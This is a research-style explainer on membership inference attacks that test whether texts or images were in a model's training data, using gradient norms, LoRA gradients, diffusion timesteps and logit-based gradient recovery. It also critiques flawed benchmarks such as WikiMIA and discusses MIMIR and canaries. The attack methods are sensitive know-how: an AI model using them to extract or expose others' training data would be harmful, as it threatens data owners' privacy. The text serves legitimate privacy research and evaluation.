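Suppose a text has two tokens, with inputs $a_1=(3,4)$ and $a_2=(4,3)$. Both inputs have length 5 and their dot product is 24. If $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2$ also has length 1, each token's own gradient has a norm of 5, but the norm for the whole text depends on the direction of $b_2$:

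| $b_2$ | Squared norm | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25 + 25 + 48 = 98 | 9.9 |
| (0, 1) | 25 + 25 + 0 = 50 | 7.1 |
| (−1, 0) | 25 + 25 − 48 = 2 | 1.4 |

Gradients from different tokens can cancel in real text too. For example, a text may contain two almost identical contexts, the first followed by "cat" and the second by "dog", with the model giving each word a probability of one half both times. In the last layer, the errors for "cat" and "dog" are −0.5 and 0.5 the first time, and 0.5 and −0.5 the second time, so the two gradients nearly cancel. If "cat" had followed both times, they would have reinforced each other. The loss is the same in either case, and whether the gradients cancel or reinforce each other doesn't depend on whether the text was a member.

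In the input embedding table, only repeats of the same token can interact this way, as *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) points out.

The identity is most useful for processing many texts at once. An ordinary backward pass over a batch returns only the summed gradient, but the same pass supplies the inputs and output gradients from which the attacker can compute each text's norm. The method needs two tables with an entry for every pair of tokens. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these tables take less memory than the gradient for texts of up to about 2,900 tokens. For longer texts, it makes more sense to form the gradient, one layer at a time. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) also notes that forming the gradient becomes more efficient once texts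 are long enough.

The identity also gives only the L2 norm. The L1 and L-infinity norms depend on the gradient's individual entries, so computing all the features Wang and colleagues use still requires forming each layer's gradient.

A variant of the identity gives the dot product of two different texts' gradients, which would let an attacker compare the direction of a candidate's gradient with those of known members. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) describes this "ghost inner product" and notes that the computation it requires grows with the square of the text length and also with the number of texts to compare against.

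### Random projection

Another way to shrink a gradient is to multiply it by a matrix of random numbers with, say, 512 rows. Each of the 512 results is a random weighted sum of all the original values. This random projection approximately preserves lengths and angles, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. With 512 results, the typical error in a norm is about 3%, and two gradients at right angles will typically have a measured cosine of about ±0.04 instead of zero. The projection retains information about direction, which norms discard, but weak similarities between gradients are lost in the noise. It also mixes all the layers that go into one projection.

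Wang and colleagues grouped the layers of the 1-billion-parameter model into eight vectors of about 125 million values each and projected each one to 512 dimensions. Their attack's AUC fell to 0.59. They took this as support for using norms, but the comparison is unfair to projection because the classifier was a logistic regression, which scores a text by a weighted sum of its features. A norm is computed from squared values, so no weighted sum of the projected values can reproduce it. The classifier could only detect a tendency of members' gradients to point in a common direction. A better test would have used a classifier that can square its inputs, or added the eight norms to the features.

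Random projection can also reduce the memory needed to estimate a norm. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) multiply a layer's gradient by a random matrix with only about 32 columns and use the norm of the result as the estimate. By choosing the order of multiplication, they avoid forming the full gradient or the tables of token pairs, so memory grows in proportion to the text length instead of its square.

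With 32 columns, the typical error in the norm is at most about 12%. The attack depends on small gaps, but this error adds little to the spread because norms already vary much more from text to text. If they vary by 50%, the error raises the total spread only to about 52%.

### Gradients of added LoRA matrices

LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a pair of small matrices to each large one. The original matrix $W$ stays fixed, and the layer computes $Wx + cBAx$, where $c$ is a constant. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a LoRA rank of 16, $A$ is $16 \times 4{,}096$ and $B$ is $4{,}096 \times 16$. At the start, $A$ is random and $B$ is all zeros, so the addition has no effect on the model's predictions.

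Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, add fresh LoRA matrices to a model, run one text forward and backward, and collect the gradients without ever updating anything. With $G$ as the gradient on $W$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_B\,\ell = c\,GA^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A\,\ell = c\,B^{\top}G = 0.$$

The gradient on $A$ is zero because $B$ is zero, so the method keeps only the gradient on $B$, which has 65,536 entries compared with 16.8 million in $G$.

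Since $A$ is random, the first formula shows that the gradient on $B$ is a random projection of the gradient on the original weights, much like the one Ullah and colleagues use. LoRA is therefore a convenient way to compress the existing signal with standard software, but it doesn't give the attacker a new one. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this, since cutting the rank from 16 to 4 lowered their AUC by only 0.01 and using full gradients didn't improve it.

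They then reduce each gradient matrix to eight statistics:

- two of magnitude, which are the average absolute value and the largest row average;
- two of position, which measure how far the largest 10% of entries lie from the centre of the matrix, by row and by column;
- four of concentration, which are the share of the total in the largest 10% of entries, the share of entries below one millionth, the standard deviation of the absolute values, and the standard deviation of the row averages.

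LLaMA-7B has 32 blocks with seven such matrices each, so computing eight statistics per matrix gives 1,792 features for each text. Many of them overlap with a plain norm. The average absolute value, for example, is the L1 norm divided by the number of entries. Halving every gradient entry would generally change five of the eight statistics, but not the two position measures or the share held by the largest entries.

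The position measures are odd because the order of rows and columns in a network is mostly arbitrary. But within one fixed model, a column number always refers to the same unit, so these measures can still reflect which units a text affects most.

### Many noise levels in diffusion models

Image generators known as diffusion models make the problem worse. During training, they learn to predict random noise that has been added to an image. There are usually 1,000 noise levels, or timesteps, each with its own loss, so a single image has 1,000 gradients. In *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023, final version 2025), Pang, Wang and colleagues attacked two types of diffusion model, one with 114 million parameters and the other, a version of the text-to-image model Imagen, with about 250 million.

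Subsampling and aggregation can shrink the gradients. Subsampling uses only some of the timesteps, and aggregation combines the values that remain. A trial on CIFAR-10 compared three ways to choose ten timesteps. Searching for the most revealing ones gave an accuracy of 94.7% but took six hours. Equal spacing, the method ultimately chosen, gave 93.2% in 40 minutes, while random spacing gave 80.1% in about the same time.

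The attack has two versions, and both produce one squared L2 norm per layer. GSA₁ averages the losses from ten timesteps and runs backpropagation once. GSA₂ runs backpropagation for each timestep and averages the squared norms. On Imagen, GSA₁ took under two hours and GSA₂ took nearly six. Averaging the losses lets gradients from different timesteps cancel, just as gradients from different tokens can. GSA₂ avoids this because it computes each norm before averaging.

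To get labelled examples, Pang and colleagues trained six shadow models for each of the two smaller image datasets and two for Imagen. They trained one classifier on gradient norms and, for comparison, another of the same kind on losses, using the same number of timesteps.

| Features | CIFAR-10: accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | ImageNet: accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | MS COCO (Imagen): accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
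|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 82.2% | 2.1% | 70.2% | 0.4% | 68.4% | 1.1% |
| GSA₁ | 99.3% | 82.9% | 99.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% | 62.7% |
| GSA₂ | 98.8% | 58.6% | 98.3% | 74.3% | 99.4% | 97.6% |

This gain over the loss is much larger than in any of the experiments on image classifiers. Pang and colleagues explain it by noting that two images with equal losses can have different gradients, though that alone doesn't show that the difference depends on membership. More convincingly, they paired members and non-members of the target model's training set that had the same loss, and the classifier's internal values for the two groups formed separate clusters.

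The models were extremely overfitted, however. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models trained for 400 passes over 8,000 images, and Imagen trained for about 1,280 passes over 30,000. Randomly flipping images during training, a routine technique, cut GSA₁'s accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 99.3% to 79.3% and the loss attack's to 52.4%. Stronger random alterations reduced every attack's accuracy to about 50%. These results are good evidence that layer-wise norms can reveal far more than the loss when a model has memorised its data, but they provide little evidence about a language model that has seen each text once.

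### Computing a gradient from logits

An attacker without the weights can still compute one layer's gradient, up to a distortion, if the service reveals enough about its logits. In a language model, the classes in the earlier last-layer formula are the tokens of the vocabulary. There may be 50,000 of them while the feature vector $h$ has only 2,048 entries, so all the logit vectors $Wh$ that the model can produce lie in a space of just 2,048 dimensions. Wang and colleagues exploit this with a model-stealing method that Carlini and others published in 2024:

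1. The attacker collects the logits for many prompts and uses a standard matrix decomposition to find that smaller space. This yields a matrix $\tilde W = WA$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix (unrelated to LoRA's $A$).
2. For the text under test, the attacker solves for the features that would produce its logits under $\tilde W$. The solution is $A^{-1}h$ instead of $h$.
3. The attacker computes the error $\mathbf p-\mathbf e_y$ from the logits, which needs no knowledge of $A$ and is exact.
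4. Multiplying the two gives $(\mathbf p-\mathbf e_y)\,h^{\top}A^{-\top}$, the true gradient times an unknown matrix that is the same for every text.

If the unknown matrix $A$ were a pure rotation, it would preserve the L2 norm, but in general it stretches some directions more than others, which distorts the norm. Suppose there are two features, and $A^{-1}$ leaves the first unchanged but shrinks the second to a tenth. The feature vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) have equal lengths, but the attacker would measure 5 and 0.5.

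Wang and colleagues therefore give the classifier more than norms. They project each column of the distorted gradient from the size of the vocabulary down to 512 values, which preserves the effect of $A$ and lets the classifier learn to compensate for it. With 2,048 columns, this still produces about a million features. All of them are computed from logits, so they contain no information that the logits don't. The method worked less well than the white-box attack.

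### What the attacks cost

The supervised white-box attacks on the Pythia models took about three days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For each model, Wang and colleagues computed gradients for 20,000 training texts and 4,000 test texts. Across six or seven models, this works out to between one and two seconds per text, which is little computation compared with training even one reference model of similar size.

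Zhang and colleagues timed their LoRA method on a single text with LLaMA-7B. It took 1,001 milliseconds, compared with 70 for computing the loss alone. At that rate, a million texts would take nearly 12 days instead of 19 hours. A backward pass usually takes at most about twice as long as a forward pass, so most of the extra time probably goes into computing the statistics, and better code might remove much of it. Peak memory was about 13 gigabytes for both methods, roughly the size of the model itself, because LoRA never needs a full-sized gradient.

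## How membership tests on language models can mislead

If the members in a test are older than the non-members or formatted differently, an attack can score very well even when the model leaks nothing about its training set. Many published tests run this risk. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) report in *SoK* that at least ten new attacks on language models were tested on members and non-members collected after the model's release, usually from different periods.

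### What a sound test needs

In a sound test, as in the membership game, the tester draws both groups at random from one pool of texts before training. The tester must then treat the two groups alike, cutting texts to the same length and cleaning them the same way. The tester must also decide how to handle near-duplicates, since the training set may still contain much of a held-back news story, quoted on another site.

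All this is routine with a small image classifier, but cost and secrecy usually rule it out with large language models. Researchers therefore tend to build the two groups after a model comes out. They take older texts from a source the developer probably used, and newer texts from the same source that the model can't have seen.

A few developers publish both the training data and a random held-out portion. The most widely used example is the Pile, which was used to train the Pythia and GPT-Neo models.

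| Test set | Members | Non-members | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | Assumes that a model from the years between trained on Wikipedia |
| BookMIA | Passages from books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | Presumed for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| BookTection | An extension of BookMIA | As in BookMIA | Presumed, as in BookMIA |
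| ArxivTection | Older arXiv papers | Newer arXiv papers | Presumed from the dates |
| The Pile's own splits | Training split | Validation or test split | Published data, for Pythia and GPT-Neo |
| MIMIR | Pile training split | Pile test split, minus texts that overlap heavily with the training data | Published data, for Pythia and GPT-Neo |

In the datasets split by date, the non-member labels are usually reliable, because a model can't train on a page that doesn't exist yet. The member labels are less certain. They are well supported for Pythia, because its training data, the Pile, includes a copy of Wikipedia from before March 2020, but they are an informed guess for LLaMA and GPT-3.5, whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

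Even the Pile's membership labels are not fully accurate. According to Duan and colleagues, the Pythia models trained on the original Pile saw only about 90% of it, so roughly one in ten texts from the training split is not a member. This has little effect on a test, since it would lower a true AUC of 0.60 only to 0.59. The Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile went through the data more than once, and for these Duan and colleagues used a checkpoint saved near the end of the first pass.

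Newer test sets are designed to reduce the effect of dates. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, compare two versions of the same Wikipedia summary, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later, with lengths within 20% of each other. This removes most differences in topic but makes the labels less reliable. If a model was trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, its training data may lack the 2016 wording and may contain most of the sentences in the 2024 version. They also use WikiMIA-24, which only moves the date for non-members to March 2024, and acknowledge that it probably has the same problem as the original.

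### Classifiers that never query the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members in eight published test sets without using the target model. Their simplest rule for WikiMIA calls a text a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule found 52.3% of members, while the best published attack, which used a model, found 43.2%.

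They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which looks at which words a text contains and ignores their order, on 80% of the WikiMIA texts. On the remaining 20%, it found 94.7% of members. The results for the seven text-only sets were:

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
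| Wikipedia, Pile against August 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, Pile against August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these differences are easy to miss. The Gutenberg set contains only books originally published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members come from the same period. But the non-members were added to the website later, after Project Gutenberg had changed the text it puts at the front of each book, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". The classifier still found 16.6% of members using only the text of the books.

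Even a one-month gap produced differences in the text. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or the template name of a conference with a deadline in March. The blind classifier beat the best attack on this set by too little to mean much, and neither scored far above the 1% expected from guessing.

Meeus and colleagues ran a similar word-counting classifier and got an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA. Years were the most useful words in WikiMIA. In BookMIA, the classifier relied on fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", which reflect a change in how the texts represent contractions. On random splits of seven sources in the Pile, the same classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, so it doesn't find differences in every dataset.

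Comparing attacks with blind classifiers puts the attacks at a slight disadvantage, because the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples while many of the attacks only threshold a score. An attack that does worse than a blind classifier may still be getting some information from the model. But if a blind classifier can do as well without the model, the attack's result on that test set can't show whether it relied on the model or on the same easier cues as the classifier.

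A loss threshold can separate older articles from newer ones even if the model trained on none of them. Newer articles mention people, products and events that were not in the news when the developer collected the training data, so the model's loss on them is higher. Duan and colleagues measured this effect on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, using Wikipedia articles from the Pile as members. When they replaced the matched non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the loss attack's AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.68, and the AUC of an attack that subtracts the loss under a reference model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The target model was the same throughout, so these increases don't mean that it leaked more about its training data.

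Such a test does practical harm when someone uses it to choose a threshold. Duan and colleagues chose thresholds for four attacks that wrongly flagged 1% of the newer Wikipedia articles as members. On matched non-members from the Pile, the same thresholds wrongly flagged between 7.5% and 10.3%. A rights holder who quoted the 1% figure would understate the risk of a false accusation by a factor of up to about ten.

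### Results on matched texts

Duan and colleagues built the MIMIR test set to avoid these problems. They drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources in the Pile, took only documents of more than 100 words, and kept at most the first 200 words of each. They also drew 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the whole Pile. They ran five attacks on these texts that use a model's losses or token probabilities.

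No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub, even against the largest model. On the whole Pile, the loss attack scored 0.513 and the reference-model attack 0.558. With 10,000 texts in each group, random guessing would give an AUC with a standard error of only 0.004, so the reference-model attack did better than chance. But it would be almost useless for deciding whether a particular text was in the training set. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error is about 0.013, so many of the rankings of attacks on single sources are noise.

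Meeus and colleagues found similar results when they ran eleven attacks, including several reported to beat older ones, on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using six MIMIR sources. The AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.54. Duan and colleagues also attacked two OLMo models, whose training data is public, and again found results close to guessing.

Membership attacks can fail on ordinary text because a model has mostly seen it only once, which leaves a weak trace. The same attacks can detect text that the model has seen often enough. Researchers planted artificial sequences in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and kept back others from the same generator as non-members. Meeus and colleagues found that a reference-model attack had an AUC of 0.54 for sequences repeated 10 times, 0.62 for 100 times and 0.70 for 1,000 times. The planted sequences are stranger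 than natural text, which probably makes them easier to detect.

Researchers still use both kinds of test set, and results on the two still differ. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) proposes an attack based on the gap in probability between the actual next token and the model's most probable one. Against the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the attack had an AUC of 0.75 on the longest WikiMIA texts tested and 0.59 on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts. The plain loss attack scored 0.66 and 0.54. Kwak and Kim rightly call MIMIR the more challenging benchmark, but a large part of the reason must be that WikiMIA lets an attack exploit the dates of the texts.

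Das and colleagues suggest also running membership tests on models from DataComp-LM, a project that trained language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on random samples from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The project trained most of these models on a filtered version of their sample, so a tester has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

### Near-duplicates and overlap filters

Even with a random split, it can be unclear what counts as a non-member, because a held-out program can consist almost entirely of lines that the model trained on. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out texts also appear somewhere in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for medical papers from PubMed Central and 76.9% for code from GitHub.

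MIMIR's standard filter removes a non-member if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences appear in the training data. Duan and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which removes a non-member if more than 20% of its seven-word sequences appear there, and attack scores rose sharply. The table compares the AUCs of the loss attack on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia with those of Meeus and colleagues' word-counting classifier, which uses no language model.

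| Source | Standard filter: loss attack | Standard filter: word counts | Strict filter: loss attack | Strict filter: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PubMed Central | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GitHub | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

With the strict filter, the loss attack does hardly any better than counting words on PubMed Central and GitHub. The filter may reveal some real signal by removing non-members that were practically members, but the non-members it leaves are unlike the rest of their source, and any competent model would predict them poorly. GitHub is a problem even with the standard filter, because code repeats so much that the few files left are unusual. Meeus and colleagues recommend the standard filter without GitHub, and Duan and colleagues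 say that the strict filter isn't meant as a benchmark.

The problem comes from filtering only the non-members. A fairer method would apply the same filter to members, measuring each one's overlap with the rest of the training set. This would remove unusually repetitive texts from both groups. It would require another search through the training data, but far less computation than training a model.

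Attacks can also miss near-duplicates of training texts. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in member texts with another random token, then used thresholds that wrongly flag 10% of ordinary non-members. The reference-model attack labelled fewer than 1% of the altered texts as members, and the loss attack labelled none. Those answers are correct by the strict definition of membership, but someone worried about a leaked document would still want the altered texts flagged, since changing one token leaves nearly all of the document intact.

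### How far a strong attack can go

Weak results on matched texts could mean that the attacks are poor or that there is little membership signal to find. Hayes and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by giving the likelihood-ratio attack the reference models it needs. They trained target and reference models on random halves of one pool of web text, so the membership labels are certain and the members and non-members match. Each target model was trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, as a standard scaling rule recommends.

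| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

So there is a membership signal to find, and attacks that use less compute miss much of it. But even with 128 reference models, the AUC never reached 0.7. Doubling the number of reference models for the 140-million-parameter target improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every model size and have no firm explanation for why they varied, so extrapolating to larger models would be unwise.

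Repeating the training data made membership easier to detect. A 44-million-parameter model that saw its whole dataset once gave an AUC of 0.620. The same architecture gave an AUC of 0.744 after two passes over half the data, which kept the total amount of training the same.

Developers now often train small models on far more text than the scaling rule suggests. The smaller OLMo model saw about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the ratio in these experiments, so any one document should leave even less trace. However, the attack by Hayes and colleagues uses only losses. It is a good guide to what weaker loss-based attacks could achieve, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what an attacker with gradients could do.

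### Why supervised attacks are the most exposed

The loss attack can benefit from a difference between members and non-members only if the difference gives non-members higher losses. A supervised attack can benefit either way, because it learns whether high or low loss indicates membership. On Reddit text, the loss attack against the smaller OLMo model had an AUC of 0.464, which means members had higher losses than non-members slightly more often than not. A supervised attack using only the loss would learn to reverse the rule and reach an AUC of about 0.536. If the reversal came from a lasting difference in how the two groups were collected, it would also hold on new texts.

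Having many features makes this worse. Suppose the two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on one feature because of their dates. If the feature is normally distributed, it gives an AUC of 0.53, which is easy to overlook. A classifier that combines 100 such independent features can reach 0.76. Layer-wise gradient norms are far from independent, so the gain from combining them would be smaller, but an attack on a large Pythia model can use more than a thousand of them.

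Gradients contain a lot of information about when a text was written. The full gradient practically includes a list of the words in the text, because it covers the input embedding table. Gradient norms don't reveal which words appear, but they still tend to be larger for texts full of unfamiliar names. A classifier trained on WikiMIA could therefore learn to recognise recent writing from gradient norms alone.

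Testing the classifier on texts it didn't train on guards against overfitting, but the members and non-members among those texts still differ in date. The tester also needs to train a blind classifier on the same labelled texts and compare its results with the attack's. An even better check is to run the whole attack on another model that trained on neither group. If the attack still separates the two groups, it is detecting something other than membership.

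Members and non-members can differ in more than their dates. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes its members and non-members as coming from the same distribution, but its non-members are questions about later events or questions with wrong answers. Its supervised attack could succeed by telling true answers from false ones.

Testing many documents at once amplifies small differences, just as using many features does. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that attacks on language models work, but only when the attacker combines evidence from multiple documents. This is plausible, because averaging the scores of 1,000 independent documents could raise a single-document AUC of 0.52 to about 0.94. But averaging would raise the AUC just as much if the 0.52 came from a slight difference in writing style, so members and non-members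 need to be matched more closely in a test on whole collections than in a test on single texts.

### Why a good score is not proof of training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that neither existing nor future attacks can provide "training data proofs" for commercial models. An accuser has to show that the model's behaviour on a text would be very unlikely if the developer had left the text out, which requires other versions of the model trained without it. Outsiders don't have the training set or the exact training method, and couldn't afford to repeat the training if they did.

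Accusers usually try to estimate a test's false positive rate from texts other than the one in dispute. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this fails. Suppose models trained without the disputed text have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other unseen text is 1. An accuser who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training will find no false positives among the other texts, even though the false positive rate for the disputed text is 50%.

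They also consider choosing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This reduces the difference in dates, but the developer may have collected that particular source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the supposed members were in the training data. The method also can't show whether the model was trained on older works.

Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can mislead an author who is testing for membership, because publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles use that name.

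They allow three kinds of evidence:

- A publisher can hide a random string, called a canary, in a page before releasing it. If the model's loss on the real string is among the lowest 1% for all the strings the publisher might have picked, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%.
- A publisher can watermark a text by favouring words from a randomly chosen list, then test whether the model has picked up the same preference.
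- An accuser can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt that doesn't give the passage away.

Because canary strings are chosen at random, someone with the weights could rank them by gradient norm instead of loss and get the same protection against false accusations. But a publisher has to plant canaries and watermarks before publication, so they don't help with books already published. Extraction works on existing texts, though its guarantee depends on judging how unlikely the passage was. It may also miss members that other attacks detect, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and the success of their attack.

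The argument is persuasive when applied to accusations against closed models. It is a much weaker objection to research on Pythia, where a random split gives a sound estimate of how often an attack is right about that model's texts. Zhang and colleagues accept such tests as long as nobody applies the resulting error rates to other models.

### A checklist for reading a result

- Did someone split the texts at random before training? If the non-members are newer, assume that the score includes the date until a control shows otherwise.
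- Does published training data confirm the labels, and had the model reached those texts by the version under attack?
- Do both groups have the same length, format and filters, including any filter for near-duplicates?
- How well does a classifier do on the same texts without the model? For a supervised attack, it should have the same labelled examples to learn from.
- How much does the attack add to a plain loss threshold and a reference-model attack on the same texts?
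- What is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and did the threshold come from matched non-members?
- How many times did the model see each member? A result after ten passes says little about a model that made one.

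## Gradient-norm attacks on the Pythia models

In February 2024, Duan and colleagues reported that loss-based attacks barely worked on the Pythia models. *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, a SAFR AI Lab blog post by the *Pandora's White-Box* researchers, gives two possible explanations. Either language models trained in one pass leak very little about membership, or the attacks were too weak to detect the leakage.

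In *Pandora's White-Box*, posted the same month, Wang and colleagues argued that the attacks were too weak. Their paper was the first broad test of gradient norms on pretrained language models. On a model where the loss attack had an AUC of 0.53, a classifier trained on gradient norms reached 0.79. But the members came from deduplicated data and the non-members did not, so it is unclear how much of that score reflects membership.

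### The models and the texts

Wang and colleagues attacked seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the deduplicated Pile. They used the checkpoint at step 98,000 of 143,000, near the end of the first pass through the data, when each model had trained on about 207 billion tokens. Pythia's training examples are sequences of 2,048 tokens.

For each model, the test used 2,000 random examples from the training data as members and 2,000 texts from the Pile's validation set as non-members. With groups of that size, an attack that guesses at random will usually have an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52.

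### Thresholding a single norm

The simplest attack needs no labelled examples. It computes one norm for each text and calls the text a member if the norm is below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tried the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of two gradients, one with respect to the weights and the other with respect to the input embeddings, and only the L-infinity norm of the input-embedding gradient worked.

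| Parameters | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.591 | 0.16% | 6.4% |
| 160 million | 0.571 | 0.85% | 4.8% |
| 410 million | 0.534 | 0.83% | 4.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.654 | 0.40% | 5.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.614 | 0.10% | 5.0% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.480 | 0.05% | 4.0% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.636 | 0.00% | 5.5% |

These results fit poorly with the usual argument that training shrinks the gradient with respect to the weights, because the norms of that gradient are the ones that failed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that success with the input embeddings further weakens their motivation.

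The two gradients are connected because a language model looks up each token's vector in a table of weights, and the gradient on a row of that table is the sum of the input-embedding gradients at every position where the token occurs. At a minimum of the training loss, these gradients would sum to zero over the whole training set, but as in the one-weight model, they can do so without any of them being small.

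The L-infinity norm also discards nearly all of the gradient. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,048 input vectors of 2,048 numbers each, so its input-embedding gradient has about 4.2 million entries. The norm keeps only the largest, so one odd token can determine a text's score.

At low false positive rates, the attack did worse than guessing. At a rate of 1%, guessing would find 1% of members, and the attack found fewer at every model size. On the largest model, a threshold that wrongly flagged 20 of the 2,000 non-members found no members. The texts with the smallest norms were therefore almost all non-members, although members tended to have smaller norms overall.

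### Training a classifier on the norms

The main attack, the supervised one, combines the norms of every layer with those of the input embeddings. Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, with hidden layers of 250, 100 and 10 units, on 10,000 known members and 10,000 known non-members. They then tested both classifiers on the separate set of 4,000 texts.

| Parameters | Logistic regression: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Neural network: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
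|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.682 | 1.8% | 0.660 | 12.2% |
| 160 million | 0.679 | 6.3% | 0.632 | 6.7% |
| 410 million | 0.681 | 2.7% | 0.624 | 6.6% |
| 1 billion | 0.786 | 12.6% | 0.777 | 24.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.787 | 10.5% | 0.738 | 18.3% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.562 | 2.4% | 0.537 | 1.5% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.783 | 16.1% | 0.738 | 17.5% |

The logistic regression had the higher AUC on every model, but the neural network usually found more members at a low false positive rate.

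On the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers also compared their attacks with three that don't use gradients: the loss attack, Min-K, and MoPe. Min-K averages the loss over only the least likely tokens in a text. MoPe, an earlier attack by the same team, adds random noise to the weights and measures how much less likely the text becomes.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
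| Loss | 0.534 | 0.25% | 0.55% |
| Min-K | 0.539 | 0.25% | 0.60% |
| MoPe | 0.557 | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| L-infinity norm, input embeddings | 0.667 | 0.00% | 0.05% |
| Logistic regression on norms | 0.786 | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| Neural network on norms | 0.777 | 22.0% | 24.3% |

(The AUC for the single norm is slightly higher than the 0.654 in the earlier table, a difference small enough to come from sampling.)

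Wang and colleagues describe their attacks as "hundreds of times better" than the baselines. At an FPR of 0.5%, the neural network found 440 of the 2,000 members, the loss attack found five and MoPe found one. Random guessing would have found ten, so the ratios are large partly because the baselines did worse than chance. The network found 44 times as many members as guessing would have, which would still be remarkable for a model trained on each text about once.

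They also point out that most of the texts the network labels as members are members. That is true of this test, where the network labeled 440 members and 10 non-members as members, a precision of 98%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the same error rates would give a precision of 31%.

The network found 22% of members at an FPR of 0.5%, but only 32.5% at an FPR of 5%. So about a fifth of the members had a pattern of norms that almost no validation text shared, and the network separated the rest much less well. These members may have left a far stronger trace than the others, or they may have differed from the validation texts in some way unrelated to training. Looking at which members the network found would be a good way to decide between these explanations.

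Most of the signal came from the layer-wise norms. With these alone, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.763 on the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.680 for the three input-embedding norms alone. Thresholding the norm of the whole weight gradient had failed, but a classifier can learn that members have larger norms in some layers and smaller ones in others. Its success therefore isn't evidence that training shrinks members' gradients.

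### How many known examples the attack needs

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the 1-billion-parameter model with different numbers of known examples from each group.

| Known examples per group | Logistic regression: AUC | Neural network: AUC | Neural network: TPR at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.671 | 0.529 | 0.0% |
| 500 | 0.728 | 0.665 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.734 | 5.8% |
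| 2,500 | 0.763 | 0.743 | 12.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.770 | 0.736 | 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.786 | 0.777 | 22.0% |
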